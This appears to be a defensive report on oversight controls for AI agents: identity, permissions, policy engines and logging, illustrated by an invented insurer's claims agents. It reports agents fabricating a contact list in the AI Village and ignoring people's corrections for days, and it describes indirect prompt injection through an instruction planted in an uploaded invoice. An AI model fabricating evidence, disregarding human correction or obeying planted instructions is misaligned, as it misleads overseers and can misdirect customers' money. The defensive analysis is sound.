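# Oversight controls for generative AI, single agents and multi-agent systems

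## Three kinds of AI system and what oversight has to do

An organisation uses oversight controls to limit what an AI system may do, monitor what it does, and intervene when something goes wrong. These controls range from written rules for staff to software that blocks payments above a set amount. Which controls an organisation needs depends largely on what the system can do without a person's involvement. Three kinds of system differ in this respect. Generative systems produce text, images or code for a person to use. Single agents act through other software. In multi-agent systems, several agents affect one another.

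### What the three systems are

*COSAiS Use Cases*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a generative system as one that creates new content in response to a user's prompts, based on patterns in large datasets. A chatbot that drafts a letter is a generative system so long as it takes no action itself, such as sending the letter.

"Agent" is harder to define. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for organisations that deploy agents, says there is no consensus on the word's meaning. Most definitions include some independent planning, decision and action, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government,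 more precisely defines an agent as a language model in a loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts through tools, observes the result, and starts again. Software around the model, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. Further software gives the model its tools, files and memory. By this definition, a system without the loop is not an agent, however fluent its answers. We use "plans" here for output that we would call planning if a person had produced it, without making any claim about understanding or intent.

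A single-agent system has one such loop and no links to other agents. A multi-agent system has two or more loops, and one agent's actions can depend on another's. The link may be a message, a structured call from one program to another, or a shared folder that both agents read and write. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents because each works from its own context. An organisation can therefore end up with a multi-agent system without deciding to build one, for example when two employees' assistants start editing the same calendar.

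Where designers do connect agents on purpose, IMDA describes three simple patterns:

- **Sequential.** Agents work one after another, and each agent's output becomes the next one's input. This suits a well-defined task with known steps.
- **Supervisor.** One agent coordinates several specialists and calls on them as it would call on any other tool. The supervising agent is often called an orchestrator, and the agents under it sub-agents.
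- **Swarm.** Agents work at the same time and hand off to one another when needed, which suits open-ended work such as following several lines of inquiry at once.

Real systems often mix these three kinds. Multi-agent systems are also less common than the talk about them suggests. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, found in mid-2026 that organisations had plenty of agents but seldom deliberately connected them. The main exception was coding, where commercial products start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. In customer service, a routing agent may pass a query to a specialist agent, but usually only once and with the whole context attached, and often only one agent is active at a time. These findings come from a selection of firms in a fast-moving market, so they may not apply to other firms or stay current.

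Security guidance is beginning to follow the same division. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which began as overlays "for Securing AI Systems", lists generative, single-agent and multi-agent use as separate cases, each of which is to get its own set of security controls. In October 2026 the only draft on the project's page was an outline for a fourth case, predictive AI.

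### Action space and autonomy

Two agents built on the same model can differ greatly in what they can do and how much they decide for themselves. IMDA therefore distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy. The action space is the range of actions available to the agent, which depends on its tools and their permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on its instructions and how closely people are involved. The framework gives the example of four versions of an agent that helps with software engineering.

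| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Can list file directories, but needs approval to read a particular file; cannot write to files or reach the web | Can browse the web and read and change files, but only with a person's approval at each step, or by a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Can search and read any file to diagnose a fault; has no write access and cannot reach external systems | Can browse the web, write code, run tests, and deploy features and fixes by itself |

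The agent in the bottom left corner works unsupervised but can break very little. The one in the top right corner could do real damage, but a person must approve every step. Calling both "medium risk" would hide that they fail in different ways. The first fails by leaking or misreading what it sees, and the second fails when the person approving its steps stops paying attention.

The distinction also helps an organisation choose which control to apply. In IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions affect the severity of a failure, while its autonomy affects the likelihood. Removing a tool therefore reduces the worst possible harm, and requiring approval makes that harm less likely. An agent that operates a computer and browser directly can do nearly anything a person could do at the same screen, so granting that one tool may expand the action space more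 than granting a dozen narrow ones.

Agents also vary in autonomy. At the lowest level, a person reviews and approves every action. At the next, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database, and a person can take over or pause the work at any time. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the highest level, it needs no approval, though a person may audit its actions later.

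### What a generative system already needs

A hypothetical home insurer takes a common path, beginning with an assistant that drafts claim letters. A claims handler opens the file, asks for a letter, reads the draft, corrects it and sends it. Allianz has a comparable tool, Insurance Copilot, which offers recommendations on a claim. The handler verifies the information and makes the final decision.

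A generative AI system does nothing without a person, but it still needs controls. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that generative systems produce many kinds of output for many kinds of people in very different settings, and so may warrant additional human review, tracking, documentation and management oversight.

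The cheapest control is a usage policy, which defines what staff may and may not use the assistant for. The invented insurer might let staff use it for letters and summaries but forbid them to ask it whether to refuse a claim. Some policies exclude whole uses. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* rules out social scoring, emotion recognition to assess employees at work, and AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, even where the technology would work. A policy can also set out how staff should treat the output. According to IMDA, PwC Singapore's internal guidance describes generated report sections as a first draft that supports but does not replace professional judgement.

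The next control limits the data that the system can retrieve, which reduces the risks of both disclosure and attack. Many assistants look up documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, and anything they can look up may appear in the answer. If the letter-drafting assistant can search every customer's file, one customer's medical history can end up in another's letter. Attackers can also exploit retrieval. NIST's Generative AI Profile (July 2024) describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that the system is likely to retrieve. A claimant could, for example, put instructions in an uploaded invoice.

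Retrieval does not ensure that answers are true. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated, that is, presented false material as fact, at rates of 17% to 33%. The products have changed since, and today's rates may well be lower, but the court records below show that the problem remained in the spring of 2026.

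An input filter can stop a handler from pasting in a bank account number, or catch a prompt that tries to make the system ignore its instructions. An output filter can block abusive language or a sentence that promises payment. However, NIST notes that systems which block certain prompts and content may still produce harmful answers when a user phrases the request in a new or less explicit way. A filter that looks for forbidden content also won't catch a polite, well-formed letter that misstates the customer's cover.

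The last control is a person who checks the output before anyone relies on it. The scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions in which generated material turned out to contain hallucinations, mostly citations to cases that do not exist. It held 1,398 decisions in early May 2026, including a few where the court did not confirm that AI was used. The total gives no error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. Three entries from the last days of April 2026 list LexisNexis products or CoCounsel, tools made for legal work, as the source of the invented authorities. In *Payne v. The State*, decided on 5 May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated the trial court's order. The database lists both the prosecutor and the judge in that case as users of AI, and neither caught the fabricated cases, although the judge had a duty to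 test the prosecutor's argument.

Automation bias, the habit of deferring too much to automated systems, probably explains part of this. NIST observes that people may over-rely on generative systems as the systems grow more reliable, and that a system can support a wrong answer with invented reasoning or citations, which makes the answer look already checked. A person's signature on the draft is weak evidence that they checked it unless they had the time and the source documents to do so.

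### When the output takes effect

In its second stage, the invented insurer gives the assistant two tools, one that reads policy records and one that issues payments of up to $500. The assistant is now an agent and settles small claims itself. When a customer whose freezer thawed in a power cut asks for $180, the agent looks up the policy, compares its terms with the claim, pays, and sends the customer a letter that nobody has read first.

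If the drafting assistant misread the excess, the part of the loss that the customer bears, the handler could correct the figure in a minute. When the agent misreads it, the payment has already gone out. IMDA points out that the underlying weaknesses are familiar, since agents inherit the faults of ordinary software and of language models. In an agent, however, these faults can lead to wrong actions, actions beyond its authority, unfair treatment of some customers, altered data, and disruption to the systems it touches. Some of these are easy to put right, such as a meeting booked at the wrong hour, but nobody can recall an email sent to an outside party.

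The insurer could have a handler approve every payment. That would restore the old safeguard but use up much of the time the agent saved, which is why IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale. Oversight therefore shifts from reading what the system wrote to deciding beforehand what it may access, which actions need a person's approval, and how people will find errors that these controls miss.

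A system can also have a direct effect without being an agent. Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, with no employee reviewing the output before it reached the customer. Software extracts details from uploaded invoices, AI models compare them with the policy, and uncertain cases go to a person. This seems closer to a fixed procedure than to a loop of planning and acting.

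In the third stage, the insurer splits the agent into three. A triage agent sorts incoming claims, an assessment agent checks the cover and sets an amount, and a payment agent pays. In this sequential pattern, only the payment agent needs access to money, so the agent that opens documents from strangers cannot spend any. The drawback is that the agents now act on messages that no person reads. If the triage agent writes "power cut confirmed" when the customer only mentioned one, the assessment agent has no reason to doubt it, and a person who later reads only the payment record will see nothing wrong.

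Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, a multi-agent system that has handled food-spoilage claims in Australia since July 2025 and leaves the payment decision to an employee. One of its seven agents plans the work, others check the cover, the weather, signs of fraud and data security, another calculates the amount, and an audit agent summarises the others' decisions for the employee. The process up to that review takes less than five minutes. The review is a real safeguard, but the employee starts from one agent's summary of the other six agents' decisions, and can catch an early error only if the summary exposes it or the employee opens the file. Allianz's accounts differ in emphasis. In that account, an executive says payout decisions "are never automated", while Allianz's 2026 description of the same claims mentions only that potential rejections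 go to experienced handlers.

Nemo also shows that the number of agents in a system is a separate matter from how directly they affect the world. Seven agents whose work ends in a person's decision may need less restraint than one agent with a payment tool. An organisation also doesn't always control the number of agents. Reid and colleagues warn that when a customer uses their own agent to deal with an organisation, the system grows to include an agent that the organisation does not govern. The insurer's single paying agent, in its second stage, could already be dealing with a customer's agent.

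### The four tasks of oversight

The insurer already knows some of what it needs from running a claims department. Firms have long limited each employee's permissions, kept audit trails, and made sure that nobody both starts and approves a large payment. Reid and colleagues think these practices carry over to agents, up to a point. The insurer's three agents have separate duties on paper, but if they all run on the same model, they may share the same blind spots, which a firm would not expect of three clerks. Agents also act faster than people can intervene, and the threat of dismissal does not deter them.

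From this they identify four governance practices that are harder to maintain when agents interact. They do not present the list as complete, but most controls that organisations apply to agents support at least one of the four.

Attribution means establishing which agents and which principals (the people or organisations on whose authority agents act) caused an outcome. With one agent, this mostly requires keeping records. With several, the insurer may have to reconstruct a chain of messages afterwards, and may find that the overpayment came from a combination of steps rather than any single one.

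Authorisation means ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal. This is more complicated in multi-agent systems because one agent may start or instruct another, and the second should then have no more authority than the first could give it.

Reid and colleagues use "oversight" in a narrower sense, to mean keeping agents' activity visible enough for the responsible people to understand it and intervene. Adding agents produces more actions and messages and scatters them, so a handler who could follow one agent's reasoning may face three partial accounts of the same claim.

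Evaluation means establishing that a system is fit for its purpose, before deployment and throughout its use. Even if the insurer's triage, assessment and payment agents each pass their own tests, the insurer may still not know how they behave together. IMDA expects the number of possible outcomes to grow exponentially as agents interact.

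## Agent identity and permissions

An organisation can authorise an agent to make a payment, or trace the payment to that agent, only if its systems can distinguish the agent from everything else that connects to them. A system that receives a request has to establish who is calling (identification), verify that identity (authentication) and determine whether the caller is allowed to take the requested action (authorisation). Companies' existing arrangements suit agents badly because they were designed for either people who join and leave the company or programs whose actions a developer can determine by reading the code.

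### Why an agent needs its own identity

The quickest way to connect an agent to a company's systems is to lend it somebody's login. According to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, this has quickly become common. If one of the invented insurer's claims handlers lends an agent her login and it pays the wrong customer, the payment record names her. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out that no later log can separate an agent's use of a person's credential from that person's own actions. Neither the handler nor the insurer can therefore show whether she or the agent made the payment. Security engineers call the missing property non-repudiation, meaning that a party cannot credibly deny an action it took. Payments and the sharing of health records depend on it heavily.

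The agent also gains all the handler's other permissions. She may be able to read medical reports, change bank details and approve her colleagues' payments, when the agent needed only one of these permissions. An agent that runs on an employee's own computer, under the employee's account, also has more access than it needs, even if nobody has shared a password. NIST notes that many developers prefer to work this way, and that this makes it hard to keep a central record of agents.

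One possible fix is a service account, which belongs to a piece of software and not to a person. The account does little harm when one program with fixed behaviour uses it, but causes problems when several programs share it. If the insurer's nightly reporting job, document archive and payment agent all log in as "claims-service", the account needs the permissions of all three, the log does not record which program took an action, and withdrawing the agent's access breaks the other two.

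Accounts of this kind often rely on an API key, a fixed string that one program sends to another to gain access, or on a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. Neither proves who is presenting it. People also leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, so an agent that uses them across several tools gives outsiders more chances to copy them.

The alternative is to give each agent its own identity. IMDA recommends that this identity be unique, cryptographically verifiable, and linked to a responsible user, department or supervising agent, and that a central system issue and track it. The insurer can then find out that payment agent 3 made the overpayment and who owns that agent.

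Knowing which agent made an overpayment doesn't prevent it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), announcing guidance that it wrote with international partners, calls for strict control of privileges alongside strong identity management. According to Enterprise Security Tech's *CISA and Global Cyber Agencies Push Identity-First Security Model for Agentic AI*, the guidance describes how compromised agents with excessive permissions can approve payments or alter contracts while their audit log entries look legitimate. In such a case the log entry identifies the right agent and the agent was permitted to act, so only narrower permissions would have helped.

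### Acting for a person and acting under its own authority

The insurer's drafting assistant and its payment agent need different kinds of authority. When a handler asks the assistant to find a customer's file, the assistant should open only files that she is allowed to open. Under this arrangement, called delegation, the assistant acts on behalf of the handler, who is the principal, but remains identifiable as an agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, contrasts delegation with impersonation, in which an agent is indistinguishable from its user. Delegation requires the agent's software to prove its identity and the user to log in and agree to hand over specific permissions. The log can then record that the assistant opened the file for this handler.

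IMDA's rule of thumb is that a person should not be able to give an agent more authority than the person has. The agent's role can restrict the agent's authority further. If the handler may read and change bank details but the assistant's role covers only reading, the assistant may read them for her but not change them.

The payment agent starts when an assessed claim arrives, without a request from a handler, and acts under authority that the insurer gave it at deployment. No individual's permissions limit what it can do, so the insurer has to put those limits in writing. Some agents switch between acting for an individual and acting under an organisation's authority, so IMDA also advises organisations to record the capacity in which an agent acted.

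Most of these arrangements build on the OAuth standard. According to South, its current version handles delegation well when one organisation controls both the agent and the systems, and the user is present while the agent works. It may fall short when an agent crosses between organisations, continues long after the user has left, or serves several people at once. The last case is easy to create by accident. For example, an agent in the claims team's chat channel answers everyone there, though only some of them may see medical files. If the agent uses one person's access to open a file and posts the answer in the channel, it discloses medical information to people who aren't allowed to see it, without exceeding that person's permissions. South wrote in October 2025 that no popular protocol supported shared agents.

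If a customer gives her own agent her password, the agent can log in to the insurer's website with it, and the insurer has no reliable way to tell that software is using the login. Standards bodies are working on credentials that would tie an agent to its user without copying the user's own credentials, but NIST describes that work as still at an early stage.

### One authorised action, step by step

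Two existing standards cover much of what an agent needs. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives a running program a cryptographic identity, so it can prove what it is without a stored password. OAuth gives a program limited access to another service through a token. For example, a user can let a website access their calendar without giving it their calendar password.

The steps below follow a $180 payment for the contents of a thawed freezer. Oswal and Cadeddu, who build an agent control system at Aurite AI, trace a support agent's email through a similar sequence. Their sequence does not include the OAuth token in the second step.

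1. The payment agent starts, and a small helper program beside it requests a credential. The identity system checks facts that the agent cannot choose for itself, such as which software is running, where, and under which account. It then issues a credential that expires within minutes. Nobody has typed a password into a configuration file, so nobody can steal one from there.
2. The agent presents this credential to an authorisation server and receives a token. The token identifies the agent, the service that may accept it, and what it permits. An ordinary token might permit "payments" in general. An OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows finer terms, such as a payment on one claim up to a stated amount. Another extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to a key that the agent holds, which makes a stolen copy much less useful.
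3. The model produces a call to the payment tool, with a claim number, an account and an amount. So far this is only text.
4. The harness sends the call to a policy engine, a program that compares requests with written rules. The engine takes the agent's identity from the secured connection and ignores any name that appears in the message. It also reads the amount and the account, because a rule that merely lets the agent reach the payment service leaves open which payments it may make.
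5. The payment service carries out the call only if the policy engine has approved it, and the agent has no other route to the bank. If the engine is out of service, the payment waits.
6. The token expires, and soon afterwards so does the credential. The next claim requires a new token.

NIST observes that short-lived agents are common, but that many of the people who deploy them do not realise the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived. If a credential remains valid after the agent's task ends, someone who steals it can still use it.

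Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that had no authentication in its first version and now relies on OAuth. The agent authenticates to an MCP server, which must then log in to the system that does the work, such as a customer database. This second login is also a weak point. South found that MCP had not fully standardised it and that it often relied on custom code. An organisation can therefore issue a narrow token for the first connection and, without noticing, use one broad permanent key for the second.

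### Three calls by the payment agent

The insurer gives its payment agent a single tool. The policy engine permits a payment when the assessment agent has approved the claim, the account matches the one on the policy file, the amount is $500 or less, and the claim has no earlier payment. A second payment on the same claim goes to a handler. The engine blocks everything else.

The first call is to pay $180 for the freezer. The claim is approved, the account matches, and the file shows no earlier payment, so the engine allows the call and the customer receives her money within seconds.

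The second call concerns a different customer, whose uploaded invoice contains an instruction to use new bank details. The summary of the claim includes that instruction, and the model produces a call to pay $480 into the new account. The engine compares the two account numbers and blocks the call because they differ. It does not have to detect an attack, which would be difficult. If the customer is honest and has recently changed banks, he has to update his details through the usual process and wait a little longer. That inconvenience is the trade-off for stopping the fraud.

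Two days later the freezer customer writes that she forgot to list $95 worth of fish. The assessment agent approves the addition. The amount is small and the account matches, but the claim already has a payment on it. The new call could be a real supplement or a duplicate caused by an upstream fault. The rules can't distinguish the two, so the engine sends the call to a handler with both claims attached. The vendor SpruceID has proposed that approval requests be self-contained, so that an approver can understand them later and out of context. If no approver is available, IMDA advises denying the action by default.

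The agent cannot change bank details, read medical reports or write to customers, because the insurer gave it no tools for those things. This is the simplest form of least privilege, and it adds no overhead at run time because the engine has no such calls to check.

### Why an instruction is not a permission

The insurer could have relied only on an instruction telling the agent to "never pay into an account that is not on file". IMDA groups structural and rule-based controls together and prefers them to controls that work through a model or a prompt, especially for higher-risk actions.

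| Kind of control | Example at the insurer | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The agent has no tool for changing bank details | Somebody adds the tool, or a second route to the same records exists |
| Rule-based | The policy engine blocks payments to any account not on file | The rule leaves out a case, or the file is wrong |
| Model-based | A second model flags claims that resemble fraud | It misses a new pattern, or flags honest customers |
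| Prompt-level | The instructions forbid payments to new accounts | The model produces the call anyway |

The failures in the first two rows come from people's mistakes, and an administrator can look for them by reading the configuration. The failure in the last row can happen even when everything is set up correctly. An instruction in a prompt makes some of the model's outputs more likely than others, but the payment service never receives it. A permission is a setting in the system that receives the call, so a call without permission fails whatever text the model has read or produced. The line hidden in the invoice and the insurer's own instruction both reach the model as text, and the model may follow either, but neither affects the comparison of the two account numbers.

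Prompt-level safeguards also vary between users, who may phrase them differently. They are still useful because a sensible instruction reduces the number of calls the engine has to block, and because fixed rules can't handle some risks. For example, IMDA says a model-based safeguard can be the most effective kind against harmful content because such content takes so many forms.

A rule's effectiveness depends on where it runs as well as what it contains. Oswal and Cadeddu call checks inside the agent's own program the most common approach and structurally the weakest. A fault that crashes the agent can also disable the check, and the team building the agent can edit the check, which is tempting when a deadline is close. Putting the check in a separate policy engine with a different owner removes that temptation.

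South warns that agents operating a browser or a whole computer can bypass the controls organisations place on direct calls between programs. If the payment agent could click through the bank's website as a person would, the rules on its payment tool would not constrain it. NIST adds that even an agent with strictly limited authority may gain more by exploiting a vulnerability or finding an abandoned credential. Limiting an agent's permissions therefore also depends on fixing vulnerabilities and removing abandoned credentials in the systems around it.

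Tests need the same boundaries as live operation. Suppose the insurer tries out a new version of the payment agent on a copy of its claims system, with instructions that describe everything there as simulated. If the copy still has the live payment key or a network route to the bank, the agent's test payments will move real money. The word "simulated" affects what the model produces but not where its calls go. Isolating the test would prevent this, by using a network with no outside access and credentials that work only inside the test. IMDA recommends self-contained environments with limited network and data access for high-risk tasks such as running code, and the advice applies at least as strongly to an agent whose behaviour nobody has yet observed.

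### What NIST proposes

Most of these pieces exist, but few organisations have combined them for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show how. It is a concept paper from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds worked examples from commercial products. It imposes no requirements, and much of it consists of questions to the public.

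The project would cover five areas: identifying agents so that access systems can distinguish them from people, using OAuth and written policies to control what agents may do, linking each agent to the user it acts for, logging each agent's actions under its own identity, and tracking where its prompts and data came from. This tracking could help with the hidden line in the invoice, because a policy engine could apply stricter checks to the new account number if it had a record that the number came from a customer's upload.

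Besides OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, the standards under consideration include OpenID Connect, which adds proof of login to OAuth; SCIM, which automates creating and removing accounts; and Next Generation Access Control, which covers detailed access rules. The eventual result would be a practice guide. The first phase leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not help the insurer with its customers' agents. It also leaves out systems that only retrieve documents and generate text.

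The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk, reports over 600 formal responses. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), announces a summary of the comments on an online resource hub and invites further feedback with no fixed deadline.

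NIST's August post draws on the same comments and on discussions with others in the field. It describes the main problems as old ones that agents make worse: shared credentials, keys that last too long, overly broad access, agents running on local user accounts, and too much reliance on human approval. It also reports that organisations and identity-system vendors agree that agents should have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to whoever operates them.

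Responses to a separate NIST consultation on the security of agents in general were similar. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Ericsson among the organisations that asked for distinct agent identities, limited authorisation and very fast withdrawal of access. Filers agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of these companies sell identity or security products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from the firms that have to pay for such products.

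### Can anyone list an agent's needs in advance?

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The principle assumes that someone can specify what the task needs, which Booth and colleagues include among their open questions because an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". A developer can list every call a conventional program makes by reading its code, but an agent chooses its calls as it works, and part of its value lies in finding approaches that nobody planned. Granting broad permissions in advance abandons the principle, while granting narrow ones makes the agent stop constantly for approval, and people will begin to approve without reading. South recognises the same conflict between authorising a flexible agent in advance and keeping its privileges small.

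One approach is to authorise an agent's purpose and leave the steps open. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a signed credential, which the company calls a Verifiable Credential of Intent. The credential specifies which employee records the agent may use, the rates for compulsory contributions, the limits on expense claims, and the maximum total bank transfer. Every action passes through protected hardware outside the agent, which blocks anything beyond those terms. The hardware also stores names, salaries and account numbers, and the agent works with reference codes instead.

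The reply answers part of the objection, because nobody had to list the payroll agent's steps. But somebody did have to work out the credential's limits from the purpose, which was possible because payroll is much the same every month. Nobody could work out similar limits from "Sort out this customer's complaint". People also give agents instructions in emails, scanned documents and voice messages, which, as South notes, lack the clear signal of consent that a button or a form provides. If the agent itself turns these instructions into limits, the limits depend on the model's reading of the request, and an agent misled by an invoice will state a purpose that matches the invoice. Authorisation by intent therefore protects the insurer only if a person or a fixed procedure sets the terms before the agent reads anything from outside.

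Oswal and Cadeddu argue instead that the list of permitted actions can be incomplete at the start, because the decision can wait until the agent proposes a specific action with specific details. Their engine blocks any type of action that nobody has defined and records the attempt, and an operator then decides whether to write a rule for it. Suppose a claims agent at the insurer tries to issue a hotel voucher to a family with a flooded house. The insurer has never defined vouchers, so the call fails, but the next morning an employee can permit vouchers up to $150 a night. The record holds only the names of the details in the blocked call, not their values, since nobody has yet established which values are sensitive. It also keeps a single entry for each type of action, because an agent may retry a blocked call endlessly and fill the table.

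The first family still goes without a voucher that night, a burden the design places on unusual cases. The paper acknowledges other drawbacks. Every action waits for a network trip, a policy check and a written record. Every agent needs its own helper program for credentials, which has been the largest obstacle to adoption. The first governed agent takes several times as much code as an ungoverned one, although later agents reuse most of it. When the engine fails, every agent that depends on it stops. The system runs in a few private pilots, and the paper reports no measured outcomes, so the case for it rests on arguments from the people building it. According to the paper, simpler checks inside the agent are enough when its actions are few and fixed, no outside parties are involved, and nobody outside will ever need proof of what it did. The insurer's payment agent meets only the first condition,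 since it pays customers who may dispute the result.

When permissions are decided at run time, someone must still define an acceptable voucher. An engine that checks each call separately will approve ten payments of $490 on ten invented claims. A cap on the night's total, like the one in the payroll credential, would stop the tenth payment or an earlier one. Run-time decisions and a cap on the total work better together than either does alone.

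The objection is strongest against lists of steps. The insurer cannot predict every search a general claims agent will make, but it can list the far fewer ways that money and customer data leave the company. It can restrict those tightly and let the agent read more freely, though still within limits because of the risk of disclosure. This approach fails for an agent that runs its own code or operates a browser, because a single tool then gives it nearly all of those ways to send money or data out. The organisation then has to restrict the machine and network the agent runs on, and accept that this will block some useful routes.

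## Logs and traces

The policy engine at the invented insurer blocks payments that break a rule, but a wrong payment can satisfy every rule, as when a small approved claim is paid for a loss the customer's policy never covered. To find out what happened, the insurer has to rely on what its systems recorded at the time. A log is a list of events that a system writes as they occur. A trace links the entries that belong to one task, across agents and tools, so a person can follow the task from the first request to the last action.

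IMDA added logging and monitoring to its list of an agent's core components, alongside the model, tools and memory, in the May 2026 version of its framework. Some laws require logs, but an organisation usually needs to record more than the legal minimum to explain its own mistakes.

### What to record at each stage

For the drafting assistant, the insurer needs to log the prompt, the output, the model version and the user. If a customer complains that a letter promised full cover, a supervisor can compare the logged output with the letter that went out to see whether the model or the handler wrote the promise. The model version is needed because vendors replace their models, so a supervisor who repeats the prompt a month later may be testing a different one. The logged prompt should include any documents the assistant retrieved, since a wrong figure may come from an outdated policy booklet.

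Each later stage needs everything from the stage before it and more besides.

| Stage | What to add to the record | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generative system | Prompt with any retrieved documents, output, model version, user | Did the model or the handler write the wrong figure? |
| Single agent | Each tool call with its arguments and result, the authority for it, and any approval | What allowed this payment, and did the money leave? |
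| Multi-agent system | A shared task identifier, the parent step, the content of each handoff, and every write to shared files or memory | Which agent first described the power cut as confirmed? |

The log entry for a tool call should include its arguments, such as the account and the amount, because an entry that reads "payment tool called" is nearly useless without them. The result needs its own field because a call can fail or time out, and an agent that retries may pay twice. The entry should also record the identity, token and rule that authorized the call. If a person approved it, the entry should include who they were, when they approved it and what they were shown. The log should include blocked calls too, because repeated attempts to pay an unknown account may be the first sign that somebody has planted an instruction in a customer's invoice.

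With several agents, the order of events no longer reliably shows what caused what. After a storm, the insurer may be processing a hundred claims at once, and neighbouring log entries will often concern different customers. The software therefore creates an identifier when a claim arrives and copies it into every later entry for that claim, along with the number of the step that led to the entry. Reid and colleagues add that agent identifiers should distinguish between running copies of the same agent, such as two assessment agents that share a name. They also recommend logging both each message and what the agent inferred from it, so that an investigator can see where a guess came to be treated as fact.

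Agents can also influence one another without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents then took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A log of messages alone would not have included the write to a shared folder that did most to sustain the error. An entry recording who created the file, and from what source, would have exposed the error quickly.

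Developers often save only each agent's output, not its input. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, examined 184 failed multi-agent runs that other researchers had published without the agents' inputs. They concluded that a developer could not reliably identify the cause of failure in at least 21% of these runs. For their own collection, they recorded each step's full input, output and tool activity, along with the agents' configuration and the system's design.

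### One payment through three agents

A customer emails her insurer that her freezer "stopped on Saturday, probably a power cut" and claims $290 for the food. Her policy covers food spoiled by a power cut but excludes breakdown of the freezer, and she bears the first $50 of any loss. The insurer pays her $240. Ten days later she sends a repair bill for a burnt-out compressor, and a claims handler opens the trace. Every entry has the same task identifier, F-2207.

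| Step | Parent | Agent | What it received | What it did, and the result | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Triage 2 | Notice of a new claim | Opened the email: "stopped on Saturday, probably a power cut", $290 | Read access to the claims mailbox |
| 2 | 1 | Triage 2 | Text of the email | Handed off to assessment: cause "power cut, confirmed", loss $290 | Permission to route claims |
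| 3 | 2 | Assessment 1 | Handoff from step 2 | Looked up the policy: power cuts covered, breakdown excluded, excess $50 | Read access to policy records |
| 4 | 3 | Assessment 1 | Handoff and policy terms | Approved $240 and handed off to payment | Permission to approve up to $500 |
| 5 | 4 | Payment 3 | Approval of $240 | Called the payment tool: $240 to the account on file, paid | Payment rule for claims up to $500, no human approval needed |

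The handler starts at the last step and works back through the parent steps, comparing what each agent received with what it produced. The payment in step 5 matches the approval. The approval in step 4 correctly calculates the amount for a covered loss, and step 3 uses the right policy terms. In step 2, the triage agent received "probably" and produced "confirmed", so the error entered there.

She could not have found it in a log that recorded only outputs, unless the text of the email happened to appear as the result of step 1. Without the parent steps, she might also have opened the wrong handoff, because the same customer could have two claims in progress.

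Finding where the error entered does not settle which agent the insurer should fix. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, if a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch a mistake and misses it, the failure belongs to that later step, because the system could still have recovered until then. If the insurer had told the assessment agent to check causes against the electricity network's list of outages, the decisive step would be step 4. It had not, so the failure stays with step 2. The insurer could require a source before a triage agent can mark a cause as confirmed, or give the assessment agent access to the outage list. Either change would probably have stopped this payment, and the second would also catch customers' own mistakes.

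### Three ways attribution fails

Reid and colleagues identify three mechanisms that prevent an organisation from attributing an outcome to an agent. The simplest is a missing or fragmented record. If the insurer's triage agent ran on a supplier's platform that deleted its prompts after a day, the trace would begin at step 3 and would not show where "power cut, confirmed" came from. Attribution to a person can fail similarly when one agent serves a whole team and the log doesn't record who requested each task.

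A complete record can also make the decisive step hard to find. A trace of several hundred steps may contain a dozen mistakes, including some that an agent later corrected and some that only repeat an earlier one. The most visible mistake is often the last, because that is where the wrong answer or payment appears.

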